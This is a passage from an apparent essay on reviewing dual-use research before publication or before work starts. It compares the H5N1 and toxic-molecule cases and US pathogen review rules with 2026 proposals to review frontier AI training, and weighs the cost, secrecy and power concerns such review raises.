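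Drug researchers faced a similar choice about what to publish when they changed a system that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it favoured them. Within six hours it had designed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Urbina and colleagues published a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) but withheld the molecules.

Secrecy can also protect researchers from criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, partly to avoid advancing capabilities. Two years later it reported that its main new line of work had largely failed. Outsiders could not point out mistakes while the work was under way, and they still can't judge what the secrecy prevented.

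Commercial motives make some decisions even harder to interpret. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for omitting GPT-4's size and training method from its 2023 technical report. A company that wanted to keep its lead would have omitted these details without any assessment of risk.

In all these cases, concern about misuse seems to have affected what people published, at least for a time. The researchers or companies made each decision themselves, after finishing the work.

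### Review before the work starts

Two experiments with bird flu showed biologists how little a late review can do. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The altered viruses already existed when a US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details. The board changed its mind a few months later, after the teams revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012.

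The US government introduced a review policy for research on dangerous pathogens and toxins in 2012 and expanded it in 2024. Under the 2024 policy, a federally funded project needs review if it involves a listed pathogen or toxin and scientists can reasonably expect one of nine outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resist treatment, and helping it escape detection. The lead scientist checks the project against the list, and a committee at the institution weighs the risks and benefits. The funding agency has to approve a plan for reducing the risks before the work begins. A government department also reviews projects that might produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

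On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and the office missed that deadline. The order also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or more infectious, at least until the new policy was ready. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Until a replacement takes effect, laboratories have to follow both the 2024 categories and the suspension.

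Here an assessment can stop a planned experiment, but the rules have gaps. The mousepox experiment that Bostrom described would probably have passed, because mousepox was not among the fifteen agents and toxins on the 2012 list and the Australian team did not expect such a deadly virus. The US rules also depend mainly on federal funding, so a company that pays for its own work can often avoid them.

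AI research has no list comparable to the biological one. The closest equivalent is question 12 of the x-risk sheet, which names general goals such as reasoning, planning and efficiency. If those goals triggered compulsory review, a large part of machine learning would have to be reviewed. The biological list is manageable because it covers only projects that involve both a dangerous agent and a dangerous outcome. An AI list would probably also need two conditions, such as a particular kind of capability and a system powerful enough for that capability to matter. People would then have to agree on the capability, and the scores for robustness and preference learning suggest that they would not.

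### Proposals to review AI development

The main proposals of 2026 avoid that disagreement by reviewing models. In November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training runs it considered too dangerous. The plan also includes the waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

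Reviewers can test a model, and can at least compare a planned training run with earlier ones. But a researcher who found a way to train models with half the computation would apparently need nobody's permission to develop or publish the method, even though it would make every later training run more powerful. The waiting period comes closest to judging research directions, because it treats safety and capabilities projects differently. But inspectors would decide only what one model may work on, and people could continue the same project by other means.

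*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that AI company employees signed in July, asks for the means to slow automated AI development as a whole. It doesn't assess research directions either. A general slowdown has an advantage if assessors can't tell safe directions from dangerous ones, because it doesn't depend on their judgement. But it also slows any safety research that relies on the same systems, unless somebody decides which research to exempt.

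### Cost, secrecy, box-ticking and power

NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, and spending three hours carefully reviewing each one would take about 35 years of full-time work. Biologists limit the work of review by screening. If a few short questions were used to select 2% of those papers for a panel that spent 20 hours on each, the work would fall to under five years. This approach depends on researchers recognising that a project is risky when they answer the questions, which the mousepox team could not do.

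Companies also have reasons not to show outsiders their plans. A leak could help competitors, and a public list of forbidden directions would show reckless developers where to look. Supporters of review can answer that a small trusted group can check a secret without publishing it. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that, after the cryptography announcement, Britain's cybersecurity agency received a US briefing and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Reviewers would find it harder to check a prediction about research that nobody has done.

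Impact statements were often a box-ticking exercise. The Stanford scheme did better, probably because researchers could not get the money until they had discussed their answers with a panel. The National Science Foundation applied similar pressure more simply, by returning proposals unread if they lacked a safety plan. A question about capabilities would be easy to add to such a plan, but reviewers would still need to know what a bad answer looks like.

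The most serious objection is that reviewers would gain power over other people's research. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A leading company such as Anthropic, which Amodei runs, can survive assessments and delays that might ruin a smaller one. However, his proposal covers only frontier developers, so it would bind Anthropic from the start and would not apply to most small companies until they caught up.

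The same worry applies to researchers who review their rivals. A proposal on preference learning might fail if Critch sat on the panel and succeed with another panel. A rejected grant applicant can try a funder with different views, but a company that the government forbids from training a model has nowhere else to apply. A mistaken assessment would therefore do far more damage in a government decision than on a grant panel.
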